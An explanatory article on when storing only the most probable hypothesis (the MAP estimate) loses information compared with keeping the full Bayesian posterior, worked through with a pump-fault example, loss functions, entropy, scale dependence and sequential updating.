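# Keeping the most probable hypothesis or the full posterior: what an argmax discards and when a point estimate is enough

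## What is a posterior, and what is stored when only its most probable value is kept?

In Bayesian statistics, a posterior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner assigns to all the possible values of an unknown variable after taking the evidence into account. The variable might be the cause of a breakdown, the mass of a particle or the disease behind a patient's symptoms. The value with the highest posterior probability is called the maximum-a-posteriori (MAP) estimate. The reasoner can record the whole posterior or only the MAP estimate. The MAP estimate is shorter and easier to pass on, and sometimes it is all anyone will need. At other times, a later reader needs something that was left out and cannot work it out from the MAP estimate alone. The question of when the difference matters comes up in statistics, decision theory, control engineering, philosophy and psychology.

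### From prior to posterior

A technician examining a failed pump assumes that exactly one of three faults caused the failure: a leaking seal, a worn bearing or a stuck valve. Each possible cause is a hypothesis, a claim that may be true or false. From past failures of the same model, the technician assigns a probability of 0.4 to the seal, 0.4 to the bearing and 0.2 to the valve. (All the figures are invented.) These starting probabilities are the prior.

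Then the technician reads the pressure log and finds that the pressure fell slowly over the last hour instead of dropping all at once. The probability of a slow fall might be 0.5 if the seal were leaking, 0.3 if the bearing were worn, and 0.4 if the valve were stuck. These probabilities are the likelihoods. They don't have to add up to 1, because each assumes a different fault.

A likelihood, the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis, is easy to mistake for a posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the difference with American mortality figures for 2000. Of the people who died that year, 57% were 75 or older, which is the likelihood of being that old given death. About 8% of people 75 or older died, which is the posterior probability of death given that age. Using the 57% as an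 old person's risk of dying would overstate the risk by a factor of about seven.

Bayes' rule turns the likelihood around:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the bar "|" means "given". P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, which the technician gets by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and adding the products. For the pump, the sum is 0.40.

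| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of a slow fall | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Bearing | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| Valve | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.2 |

The same calculation is often easier in odds, which compare two hypotheses by the ratio of their probabilities. Before the technician read the log, the odds of seal to bearing were even. A slow fall in pressure is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, times as probable with a leaking seal as with a worn bearing, and this number is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, here 5 to 3. This calculation doesn't require P(E) or any probabilities for the valve.

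Evidence usually arrives in stages, so the posterior from one round becomes the prior for the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes philosophers' standard rule for the simplest case, in which a person learns something for certain. The person sets their credence, or degree of belief, in every excluded possibility to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor until they add up to 1 again. If an inspection shows that the valve works, the seal's probability rises to 0.625 and the bearing's to 0.375. The odds between them are still 5 to 3, because the inspection provided no evidence for one over the other.

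Bayesians have long disagreed about where the first prior should come from. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians also require it to be free from bias, which for many of them means spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason to do otherwise. This disagreement affects whether 0.5 is the right number for the seal, but it doesn't settle what to do with that number.

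### Two records of the same evidence

Suppose the plant keeps two maintenance logs. The technician writes "seal" in one and "seal 0.5, bearing 0.3, valve 0.2" in the other. Both entries are records, meaning something stored about a variable for later use, and both are based on the same prior and the same pressure log.

The short entry is the result of an argmax, which returns the option with the highest score and drops the scores. Applied to the three posterior probabilities, argmax returns the word "seal" without its probability of 0.5. The most probable cause may not have a better than even chance of being the actual cause, and here the seal's chance is exactly even.

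For a continuous variable, such as a length or a mass, the posterior is a curve of probability density, and the MAP estimate is the value at its peak. The MAP estimate is one of several point estimates, single values that stand in for a posterior; the mean and the median are others. Physicists who measure the mass of the Higgs boson must choose between reporting the full posterior and a point estimate. *Probability and Statistical Inference* calls the posterior "a complete statement of the results of an inference", but grants that everyone wants one mass and some idea of how well the experiment has measured it. A MAP estimate provides a mass but doesn't show how well it was measured.

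### Choosing an action and storing a hypothesis

The technician has time to replace one part of the pump today, and replacing the wrong one loses a day of output. A loss function specifies how much is lost by taking each action in each possible state of the world. The expected loss of an action is the average of its losses, weighted by the posterior probabilities. Replacing the seal has an expected loss of 0.5 days, because there is a 0.5 probability that the seal is not the faulty part. The expected loss is 0.7 days for the bearing and 0.8 days for the valve, so the technician should replace the seal.

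The best action here matches the most probable hypothesis only because every mistake has the same loss. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) shows that the MAP estimate is the best choice in that case. Christopher Bishop's textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* has an example with very unequal losses. A doctor reads an X-ray and must class the patient as having cancer or as healthy. Calling a healthy patient ill has a loss of 1, for distress and further tests, while calling a patient with cancer healthy has a loss of 1,000. Suppose the probability of cancer is 1%. Classing the patient as healthy then has an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and classing the patient as ill has an expected loss of 0.99. The doctor should class the patient as ill, although "healthy" is the most probable state by 99 to 1. With these losses, the doctor should do so whenever the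 probability of cancer is above 1 in 1,001.

In both cases somebody ends up taking a single action. The technician cannot split a repair between the seal and the bearing in proportion to their probabilities. But choosing which part to replace does not require discarding the uncertainty about which one is at fault. The technician can install a new seal and still record in the log that the bearing is to blame with probability 0.3.

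The statistician John Tukey made a related distinction in a 1955 dinner talk. He described deciding as choosing to "act for the present as if" something were so, without committing to its truth. Daniël Lakens summarises the talk in *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions* (2022) and adds that a sensible person can even act as if two incompatible things were true, by buying a train ticket for a holiday in three months and also life insurance in case they die tomorrow. Someone who kept only one of those hypotheses could not justify both purchases.

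Bishop therefore splits the problem into an inference stage, which produces the posterior probabilities, and a decision stage, which combines them with the losses. Storing the decision as if it were the posterior can mislead later readers. The entry "seal" accurately records which part the technician replaced, but the next shift is likely to read it as the reason the pump failed. The entry doesn't show that the seal had only an even chance of being the cause.

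The biostatistician Frank Harrell makes the same complaint about a whole branch of machine learning. In *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), he argues that a classifier, a program that outputs a label such as "diseased" instead of a probability, makes a premature decision for people when its designers don't know the consequences for them. For example, the person who would carry an umbrella should be the one to weigh that small nuisance against the forecast chance of rain. Doctors often reply that they must eventually either treat or not treat, so they need a yes or a no. Harrell answers that the doctor and patient should make that decision, because they know the stakes, and that when the probability is middling, the best choice is often to get more data.

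Harrell allows an exception for a program that reads printed letters. It can reasonably output only "B", because there is one right answer, the signal is strong and close calls are rare. This seems right, and it limits the complaint. Keeping only the most probable value loses little when nearly all the probability is on that value, which is far from true for the pump.

### Why single values persist

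People and systems go on storing single values because a full posterior takes more memory, more computation and more words to pass on.

In the pump example, the technician can find the most probable cause by comparing the products 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, without dividing them by their sum, 0.40. Skipping the division saves little work with three causes, but in a model with many continuous parameters the sum becomes an integral that may be very hard to calculate. Finding the peak of the curve doesn't require that integral, only a search that moves uphill. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a guide for scientists who fit simulators to data, recommends such a search for those who want a single "best" value. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) notes that researchers often use the MAP estimate because it is easier to compute, even though the posterior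 mean has a smaller average squared error.

Memory is the tighter constraint when the list of hypotheses is open-ended. Software agents built on large language models, for example, keep notes from one session to the next, and Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, find that existing designs generally store one conclusion per entry. In their example, an agent calls an online service several times, gets no reply and records that the service has failed. A temporary limit on the number of requests would also explain the missing replies, but the note omits this possibility. Liao and colleagues describe such a note as the argmax of a posterior over the possible explanations, with the other explanations and all the probabilities discarded. This is an idealisation, because the agent may not have calculated any probabilities, but the entry has the same form either way. They also concede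 that keeping an exact posterior is impractical when new explanations can appear at any time.

Tukey thought that science cannot rely on decisions alone because researchers need to communicate. They are too many and too scattered to meet and pool their evidence, so they pass on conclusions, which are statements that others should accept until unusually strong evidence turns up against them. This argument supports reporting single values, but only for statements that somebody has established with high confidence. Tukey thought much less of passing on decisions. *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We're Having Tukey for Thanksgiving* (Esarey, 2013) quotes his remark that it helps a scientist little to learn that a colleague, with different evidence and in a different situation, chose to act as if something were true. By that standard, the entry "seal" is a decision that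 looks like a conclusion. Esarey doubts that the two are easy to separate in practice, because the same statistical test can produce either. If so, a reader who has only the result cannot tell which one it is.

### What a record is for later

How much the missing probabilities matter depends on how the log is used. One use is updating, as when a laboratory finds metal particles in the pump's oil and an engineer wants to combine that finding with what the technician already knew. Bayes' rule requires a prior, and the engineer can get one only from the log.

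An engineer may also consult the log when the plant manager asks how likely the pump is to fail again within the month. That likelihood differs depending on whether a seal, a bearing or a valve was at fault, so the answer depends on how probable each cause is, even though the manager didn't ask about the cause.

Finally, someone may have to use the log to make a decision, perhaps one the technician never had in mind. The losses attached to each action can also change, for example when the supplier runs out of bearings or a stoppage that used to last a day now lasts a week. Bishop notes that someone who has kept the posterior probabilities can put the new losses into the same formula to find the new best action. With only the old choice, they would have to start again from the original data, which may no longer exist.

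## What does the most probable value leave out?

A second pump fails in the same week. This time the technician finds stronger evidence, and the posterior is 0.98 for the seal and 0.01 each for the bearing and the valve. The log keeps only the most probable cause, so both pumps are entered as "seal". The technician has an even chance of being wrong about the first pump and a 1 in 50 chance of being wrong about the second, but nobody can tell from the log which diagnosis is less certain. Argmax turns many different posteriors into the same value, so no calculation on that value can recover the original posterior.

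### One entry for many posteriors

Every posterior over three hypotheses is a point in a triangle. At each corner, one hypothesis has probability 1. Along an edge, the hypothesis at the opposite corner has probability 0, and at the centre each hypothesis has probability one third.

The MAP estimate divides this triangle into three equal regions. The seal's region is a four-sided figure with vertices at the seal's corner, the midpoints of the two edges that meet there, and the centre of the triangle. Every posterior inside it produces the entry "seal", even near the centre, where the seal's probability is barely above one third.

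The entry leaves out the margin between the seal and the runner-up, which is 0.2 for the first pump and 0.97 for the second. It also omits which cause is the runner-up, since (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) both produce the entry "seal". Nor does it record which causes someone has ruled out. An inspection that clears the first pump's valve moves the posterior to the edge of the triangle, but the entry is "seal" before and after, so a later reader may well inspect the valve again.

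Entropy measures how spread out a posterior is. Its formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses and the unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when one hypothesis is certain, and for three hypotheses it reaches its maximum of about 1.58 bits when all are equally probable. The first pump's posterior has an entropy of about 1.49 bits, close to complete ignorance. The second pump's has about 0.16 bits.

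A standard theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what anyone can get back from a record. It uses mutual information, the average number of bits by which reading one thing reduces the entropy of another. If X is the true fault, Y is the evidence and Z is anything computed from Y alone, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Processing the evidence can preserve or lose information about the fault, but it can't add any. The posterior keeps all the information the evidence contains about the fault, which makes it a sufficient statistic, and the loss occurs when we take the argmax.

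To estimate roughly how much information is lost, suppose that half of all "seal" entries come from posteriors like the first pump's and half from posteriors like the second's. For a reader with the full posteriors, the average entropy is 0.82 bits. A reader with only the word "seal" must average the two posteriors, giving (0.74, 0.155, 0.105) and an entropy of 1.08 bits. The short log therefore loses about 0.26 bits per entry. Even this reader needs to know how often each kind of posterior occurs, which the log doesn't record either.

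### Filling in a form with several fields

Many records have more than one field. Suppose a form asks which part failed, a or b, and which supplier made it, 1, 2 or 3. Supplier 1 makes only part a, and the other two make only part b. The posterior is as follows:

| | Supplier 1 | Supplier 2 | Supplier 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part a | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Part b | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
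| Total | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

The most probable combination, or joint MAP estimate, is (a, 1), with a probability of 0.4. Choosing the most probable value for each field separately gives (b, 1), because part b is more probable than part a and supplier 1 is more probable than either of the others. That combination has a probability of 0, because supplier 1 doesn't make part b.

The impossible answer, (b, 1), gets exactly one field right whichever combination is true. The joint MAP estimate, (a, 1), gets both right with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise gets both wrong, so it averages 0.8 correct fields. This makes (b, 1) the better choice for minimising the expected number of wrong fields, while (a, 1) is better when the whole form needs to be right.

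The same choice comes up in hidden Markov models, which researchers use to infer a sequence of hidden states from noisy observations, for example to find genes in DNA. In *A generalized risk approach to path inference based on hidden Markov models*, Lember and Koloydenko (2010) compare the most probable sequence as a whole (the joint MAP sequence) with the sequence built from the most probable state at each position. Choosing position by position maximises the expected number of correct states but can produce a sequence with zero probability. In one example with real data and only six hidden states, the two methods differed by more than 13% in accuracy.

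One fix is to allow only possible sequences. On the supplier form, this picks (b, 2) or (b, 3), which tie at 0.9 correct fields on average, so its answer differs from both earlier ones. Another is to maximise the expected number of correct neighbouring pairs. Lember and Koloydenko found that this can return an impossible sequence even when the position-by-position method returns a possible one.

Keeping the full probabilities for each field doesn't solve the problem either, because they leave out the dependence between the fields. A reader who had only the totals in the table might multiply 0.6 by 0.4 and give (b, 1) a probability of 0.24. That would make (b, 1) the most probable of the six pairings, although it is the only one that supplier 1 rules out.

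The joint MAP estimate also depends on how finely the form divides the possibilities. If the form listed suppliers 2 and 3 as a single option, "2 or 3", then part b from "2 or 3" would have a probability of 0.6 and would replace (a, 1) as the most probable combination, even though the evidence would be the same.

### Moving the peak by changing the scale

For a continuous variable, the choice of scale has a similar effect. Suppose an engineer tests four pumps of a new model and one fails. With a flat prior over the failure probability p, the posterior is a Beta(2, 4) distribution, with density proportional to p(1 − p)³ and a peak at p = 0.25.

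A colleague with the same prior beliefs and the same data prefers to work in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A density is probability per unit of the scale, so it changes when the scale does. A small step in log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times the size of the step, so the colleague multiplies the density by p(1 − p). This gives p²(1 − p)⁴, which peaks at p = 1/3. The two engineers agree on the probability that p lies in any given range, yet they report different MAP estimates.

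Evans and Jang (2011), in *Inferences from Prior-based Loss Functions*, call this a serious defect, since there is usually no good reason for an analysis to depend on the choice of scale. They also point out that most other Bayes estimates for continuous variables have the same problem. In this example, the posterior mean is 0.333 on the probability scale, but the mean of the log-odds corresponds to a probability of 0.303. The median is about 0.314 on both scales, because half the probability lies below the same point on either one. The problem doesn't arise with a finite list of causes, because renaming the causes doesn't change their probabilities.

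Evans and Jang propose instead reporting the value with the highest ratio of posterior to prior. A change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels, so both engineers would report 0.25. But the value whose probability rose by the largest factor can still be improbable. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 80% of people with it and 5% of people without it. A positive result raises the probability of disease to only about 14%, but the ratio rule returns "diseased" because that is about 14 times the prior.

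### High peaks that hold little probability

A high peak may also be too narrow to hold much probability. *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) gives an example in which a sharp peak at 0 holds 10% of the probability and a broad hump around 10 holds the other 90%. The density is about 0.40 at the sharp peak and 0.12 at the top of the hump, so the MAP estimate is close to 0. For such cases, *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective* (2020) recommends choosing the peak with the most probability, found approximately by multiplying each peak's height by its width.

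With many variables, even a single symmetrical peak can be far from nearly all of the probability. Suppose a plant has 100 gauges with independent Gaussian errors, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable set of errors, the MAP estimate, is zero for every gauge. But each squared error averages 1, so the sum of the squares averages 100, and the true set of errors is typically about √100 = 10 units from the MAP estimate.

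The density really is highest at zero. There is just very little room near that point. The probability of being at distance r from the peak is proportional to

r⁹⁹ × exp(−r² / 2)

The probability in a thin shell around the peak is the product of the shell's volume, which grows quickly with radius in 100 dimensions, and the density, which falls. *SunBURST* (2026) gives the shell with the most probability a radius of 10.0 and a standard deviation of 0.71. More than 99% of the probability lies between 8 and 12 units from the peak.

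In *Bayesian inference*, Loredo and Wolpert (2024) show the same effect with 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, which is about 10¹²⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 800 heads. But anyone who knows the coin's bias would predict about 800 heads, because sequences with about 800 heads are so numerous that together they have almost all the probability.

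Information theorists use entropy to describe these ordinary outcomes. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (2022) defines the typical set as the outcomes whose negative log-probability is close to the entropy of the distribution. The coin's entropy is 0.72 bits per flip. The most probable sequence, a run of 1,000 heads, has a negative log-probability of only 0.32 bits per flip, which is too far below the entropy for the sequence to be in the typical set.

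Zero is still the best guess for each gauge, and it is closer to the truth than a typical draw from the posterior would be, at about 10 units against 14. Problems arise with quantities that depend on all the gauges together. Someone who treats the MAP estimate as the truth will calculate a total squared error of 0, although it is near 100 under the posterior.

### Is the MAP estimate ever the best choice for a continuous variable?

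The Bayes act is the action with the lowest expected loss under the full posterior. When the action is to name a value, statisticians usually call it a Bayes estimate. For a finite list, such as the pump's three faults, the MAP estimate is the Bayes estimate when all mistakes are equally bad (0-1 loss). This doesn't apply directly to a continuous variable, because any exact guess is almost certain to be wrong, so every guess has the same expected loss.

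Textbooks often get around this by using a loss that is 0 if the guess is within some small distance of the truth and 1 otherwise. The Bayes estimate is then the centre of the fixed-width window that contains the most probability. The usual argument is that this centre must approach the peak of the density as the window shrinks, so the MAP estimate is a limit of Bayes estimates.

Bassett and Deride (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*, show that this isn't always true. Their counterexample is a continuous density with a sharp spike of height 1 at 0 and a flat-topped bump at every positive integer. The bump at n has a height of 1 − 1/2ⁿ and a width of about 1/2ⁿ. The bumps get narrower and approach the height of the spike without reaching it, so the MAP estimate is 0.

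A window 1/4 wide captures a probability of about 0.167 when centred on the spike at 0, and about 0.182 when centred on the bump at 2. With a window 1/16 wide, the spike has about 0.052 and the bump at 4 has about 0.058. At 1/64, the bump at 6 has the most. Some bump always captures more than the spike because the spike's density drops quickly inside the window, while a bump of the right width stays near its full height across it. As the window shrinks, the Bayes estimates therefore move off to infinity instead of approaching 0. The textbook argument fails because the location of the highest average density need not approach the location of the highest density, even though the average density in the window does approach the density at each point.

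Bassett and Deride also give a condition under which the claim holds. For some height, the region where the density exceeds that height must be bounded and contain a small ball. The counterexample doesn't meet this condition because infinitely many of its bumps rise above any height below 1. The condition always holds for densities that never fall and then rise again along a straight line. These include every log-concave density (one whose logarithm curves downwards or is straight), such as a Gaussian. The claim therefore holds for most posteriors that people work with, but the counterexample shows that the usual proof is missing a step.

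When the unknown is an entire function, such as the temperature along a rod, there is generally no ordinary density to maximise. Mathematicians instead define the most probable function as the centre of the small ball that holds the most probability as its radius goes to zero. *Classification of small-ball modes and maximum a posteriori estimators* (Klebanov, Lambley and Sullivan, 2023) finds exactly ten definitions of this kind that meet its basic requirements for a "most likely point". The ten agree for a large class of well-behaved posteriors but can differ for others.

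Even when the limit works, it uses a series of loss functions. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) proved in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* that no single loss function makes the mode the Bayes estimate for every continuous density with one peak. The proof compares two almost flat densities on the same interval, with slight peaks in different places. As both get flatter, their expected losses become the same, but a suitable loss function would have to keep favouring a different value for each. By contrast, squared error works for the mean, and absolute error for the median, across very broad classes of distributions.

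This still leaves room for a loss function designed for a particular model. Burger and Lucka (2014), in *Maximum-A-Posteriori Estimates in Linear Inverse Problems with Log-concave Priors*, found one for problems such as sharpening a blurred photograph. The data f are a known linear transformation K of the true image u, plus Gaussian noise, and the prior is proportional to exp(−λJ(u)). J is a convex function that is large for implausible images, and λ sets its weight. The loss from reporting û when the truth is u is

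‖K(û − u)‖² + 2λ D(û, u)

The first term compares the data that the two images would produce, scaled by the noise. D is the Bregman distance, the gap between J(û) and a straight-line prediction of it from J's value and slope at u. Burger and Lucka proved that the MAP estimate minimises the expected value of this loss. They also proved that the MAP estimate does at least as well as the posterior mean when the Bregman distance alone measures the error, and that the mean does at least as well under squared error. With a Gaussian prior, the two estimates are the same.

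The most probable value (the MAP estimate) and the posterior mean can differ even for a single pixel. Suppose the pixel's measured brightness is 0.8, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the prior is proportional to exp(−|u|), which favours values near zero. The MAP estimate is exactly 0, while the posterior mean is about 0.39. Over a whole image, the MAP estimate tends to leave a clean background, while the mean tends to leave a faint haze. In Burger and Lucka's test with a blurred picture of bright spots, the MAP estimate was very close to the original, while the mean was blurry and did not separate all the spots. In another test, reconstructing a scan from a limited number of angles, the two estimates were nearly identical.

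The obvious objection is that this loss function depends on the prior. A loss should measure how bad a mistake is, and misplacing a bright spot shouldn't become better or worse when someone revises their beliefs about which images are common. Burger and Lucka reply that people choose J to capture the features that matter most in an image, so it makes sense to judge errors by those features. That is reasonable for the bright spots, where position matters more than exact brightness, but less convincing when someone chose J because it was easy to compute.

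*Revisiting maximum-a-posteriori estimation in log-concave models* (Pereyra, 2016) extends the result to smooth posteriors whose logarithm curves downwards strongly enough everywhere. The loss is a Bregman distance built from the posterior. The MAP estimate minimises its expected value, and swapping the distance's two arguments makes the posterior mean the minimiser instead. Pereyra acknowledges that this loss can depend on the observed data, which some Bayesians find unacceptable, but argues that deciding how to summarise a posterior is a special case and can be done after seeing the data.

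These results support the MAP estimate as a choice of single value, but it still omits the margin, the runner-up and the dependence between pixels. Burger and Lucka consider "MAP or mean?" an uninteresting way to compare the Bayesian approach with its rivals, because they see the approach's real strength as quantifying uncertainty, which neither estimate does.

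## What goes wrong when new evidence meets a stored best guess?

An engineer later finds a vibration recording made just before the first pump failed. The probability of such a recording is 0.2 if the seal was leaking, 0.6 if the bearing was worn and 0.2 if the valve was stuck. These probabilities depend only on the fault, so the pressure log doesn't change them.

If the maintenance log holds the full posterior, the engineer multiplies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by the three likelihoods and gets 0.10, 0.18 and 0.04. Dividing by their sum, 0.32, gives about 0.31 for the seal, 0.56 for the bearing and 0.13 for the valve. The bearing is now the most probable cause. If the log holds only the word "seal", the engineer has to choose prior probabilities for the three causes before updating.

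### Three ways to read "seal"

The engineer could treat the entry as certain. The seal then has a prior of 1 and the other two causes have priors of 0. Zero times any likelihood is still zero, so no vibration evidence can make the bearing probable again. If the engineer got a recording that a leaking seal could never produce, all three products would be zero and Bayes' rule would give 0/0. The engineer would need a separate rule for withdrawing accepted claims, a problem that the philosophers Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly have studied.

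A more cautious engineer might give any cause named in the log a probability of 0.5 and divide the rest equally. The vibration recording then correctly moves the bearing into the lead, and the engineer changes the entry to "bearing". If an inspection later rules out the bearing, someone with the full posterior would give the seal 0.71 and the valve 0.29. Someone working only from the entry would have given the seal and the valve 0.25 each, and would now give them 0.5 each. That answer ignores the old failure records and the slow fall in pressure, which both favoured the seal over the valve.

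The engineer could also treat the entry as a report of known reliability. If entries like the first pump's and the second pump's are equally common, as assumed earlier, the word "seal" corresponds to the probabilities (0.74, 0.155, 0.105), and updating on the vibration recording gives about (0.56, 0.35, 0.08).

| What the engineer starts from | Seal before | Seal after | Bearing after | Valve after |
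|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| "Seal", read as certain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Seal", read as 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| "Seal", read as a report that is right 74% of the time | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

The update in the last row is correct for someone who knows only the label. Among all the pumps with a "seal" entry and this kind of vibration, the seal is at fault about 56% of the time. But the engineer has to use that figure for every such pump. With the full posteriors, the engineer would assign the seal a probability of 0.31 for the first pump and 0.96 for the second, and could see which diagnosis to change. Using the label this way also requires someone to have checked old entries against confirmed faults, and the 74% figure will go out of date if the plant hires less careful technicians.

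### Five weak observations

Reading a label at a fixed confidence does the most damage when evidence arrives in small pieces. Suppose hypothesis H starts with a probability of 0.6 and its only rival, K, with 0.4. Five independent observations follow, each 1.3 times as probable under K as under H. After n observations, the odds of K to H are

(0.4 / 0.6) × 1.3ⁿ

One reasoner keeps the full posterior, while another stores only the most probable hypothesis after each observation and gives it a probability of 0.6 when the next observation arrives.

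| Observations so far | Probability of K, full posterior | Probability of K, best guess restored to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

K becomes more probable than H in the full posterior after two observations. The reasoner who stores only the best guess raises K from 0.4 to 0.46 after each observation, sees that H is still ahead, writes down "H" and starts again with K at 0.4. After 100 observations, the full posterior would favour K by more than 100 billion to 1, but this reasoner would still believe H.

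A reasoner who resets the stored hypothesis to probability c before each update gives it up only when a single observation favours the rival by a likelihood ratio of more than c / (1 − c). With c = 0.6, the threshold is 1.5. Weaker observations have no lasting effect, so the outcome depends on whether the evidence arrives separately or together. If the same five observations arrived in one report, their combined likelihood ratio would be 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, and the second reasoner would switch to K.

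### How the order of evidence comes to matter

The order of the evidence doesn't affect a full posterior. The final odds are the prior odds multiplied by all the likelihood ratios, and a product is the same in any order. *BaRe-Mem* (2026), which describes a memory for software agents that consult other sources, has a short proof for Gaussian posteriors. The posterior's mean and covariance depend on the observations only through two sums, which are also the same in any order.

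With a stored best guess, the order of the evidence can decide the result. Suppose one observation favours K by a ratio of 2 and another favours H by the same ratio. They cancel, so the full posterior puts H back at 0.6 in either order. The reasoner who restores the stored hypothesis to 0.6 each time switches whenever an observation favours the other hypothesis by a ratio above 1.5, so the last observation above that threshold determines the final guess. If the observation for K comes first, this reasoner switches to K and then back to H. If it comes second, the reasoner ends with K.

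Treating the stored guess as certain gives too much weight to early evidence. If H and K start out equally probable, the first observation puts one of them ahead, the reasoner records it as true, and the second observation changes nothing. Other ways of reading the guess can give too much weight to late evidence instead.

There is an unusual case in which the latest result really is enough. Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, consider someone who has two hypotheses and can choose among sources with different slants. The choice that minimises the expected probability of error is a source slanted towards the hypothesis that is already ahead. If the current probability of one hypothesis is p, then after consulting the best source it becomes

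½ (1 ± √(1 − 4p(1 − p) cos²(δ/2)))

where δ measures how far apart the two hypotheses are. The latest result determines whether the sign is plus or minus. Each further consultation multiplies p(1 − p) by cos²(δ/2), whatever the result, so earlier results don't affect the answer. The latest one shows which hypothesis to favour, and the number of consultations shows how strongly. With δ at 45 degrees and even odds at the start, the favoured hypothesis has a probability of 0.69 after one consultation and 0.87 after five.

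The calculation uses the mathematics of quantum probability, and the family of sources has no joint probability distribution. The engineer can't rely on this result because the pump's pressure and vibration readings do have a joint distribution. The result still shows that the right amount of memory depends on how someone collects the evidence.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Evidence can also get too much weight if it is counted twice. Suppose the engineer changes the log to "seal 0.31, bearing 0.56, valve 0.13" without explaining why. A colleague finds the same vibration recording, assumes it is new evidence and updates the probabilities again. The bearing's probability rises from 0.56 to 0.79, even though there is no new evidence.

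Keeping the full posterior doesn't prevent double counting. The log in this example held all the probabilities, but the colleague also needed to know which evidence the engineer had already used. Multiplying the posteriors of two technicians who started from the same prior is a related mistake, because the product includes that prior twice.

Copying makes the problem worse. *Learning to Unlearn* (2025) uses a standard model in which people choose between two options one after another. Each person has a private signal that is more likely to be right than wrong, and can see all the earlier choices. If the odds are even at the start and the first two people make the same choice, the third will follow them even with a signal that points the other way. Everyone after that will do the same, so the choices from the third person on carry no information about the private signals.

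A rational observer notices this and stops updating after the second choice. If each signal is right 70% of the time, the odds stay at about 5.4 to 1. A naive observer treats every choice as fresh evidence, so after ten identical choices the odds reach about 4,800 to 1. They grow without limit as the line gets longer.

Three maintenance logs that all list "seal" could record three independent diagnoses, or one diagnosis that was copied twice. An engineer can't tell which unless the entries include their sources.

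### An algorithm that never changes its mind

The psychologist John Anderson's rational model of categorisation (1991) describes how people learn categories from examples. It assumes that learners permanently assign each object to a cluster and use the clusters to predict an object's unseen features, including its category name. They don't know in advance how many clusters there are. A new object's prior probability of joining an existing cluster is proportional to the number of objects already in it, and there is some probability that the object starts a new cluster.

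A full Bayesian learner would keep a probability for every possible way of sorting the objects into clusters. There are 115,975 ways to sort ten objects, and the number grows very quickly with more. Anderson's solution was to assign each new object permanently to its most probable cluster, given the clusters so far. Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010), in *Rational approximations to rational models*, call this the local MAP algorithm. It may not find the most probable sorting overall, because a choice that looked best after three objects may look poor after ten.

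Sanborn and colleagues compared Anderson's algorithm with particle filters, which represent a posterior by a limited number of samples. A particle filter with one sample is almost the same as Anderson's algorithm. Both keep a single sorting and never move an object once it is placed, but the particle filter picks each new object's cluster at random, in proportion to the probabilities. If a cluster has a probability of 0.6, the particle filter chooses it 60% of the time, while Anderson's algorithm always chooses it.

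One comparison used an experiment by Anderson and Michael Matessa, in which 40 people saw 16 objects in one of two orders. Depending on the order, the first eight objects drew attention to either the first two or the last two of the four features. People then divided the objects into two groups of eight, with the whole set in front of them. Order does not affect the probabilities in Anderson's underlying model, so any effect of order must come from the algorithm.

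| | How often the split followed a feature that the early objects emphasised |
|---|---|
| People | 62.5% (25 of 40) |
| Local MAP algorithm | 100% |
| Particle filter, 1 sample | 63% |
| Particle filter, 100 samples | 52% |

Choosing one of the four features at random would give 50%, so the filter with 100 samples shows almost no effect of order. The single sample matches people almost exactly, but with only 40 people the standard error is about 8 percentage points. The experiment is strong evidence that the effect doesn't always occur, but only weak evidence about the number of samples. Sanborn and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations don't settle that number. When they squared the probabilities before sampling, which favours the more probable clusters, a filter with 100 samples produced about the same effect as people did.

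Another test shows how an early assignment can reinforce itself. In experiments by David Smith and John Paul Minda, people learned two categories, each with one outlier that looked more like the other category's members. At first they usually put the outliers in the wrong category, but they learned the right one over many rounds. The local MAP algorithm can't make this correction within a single run. Once it has put an outlier into a cluster, that cluster contains an exact copy of it, which makes the same choice more probable next time. In samples of 100 runs, the outlier's first assignment predicted every later one. The single-sample filter sometimes gives the outlier its own cluster, and later copies of the outlier then tend to join it. This filter fitted the data better than local MAP under all 80 combinations of settings that Sanborn and colleagues tried.

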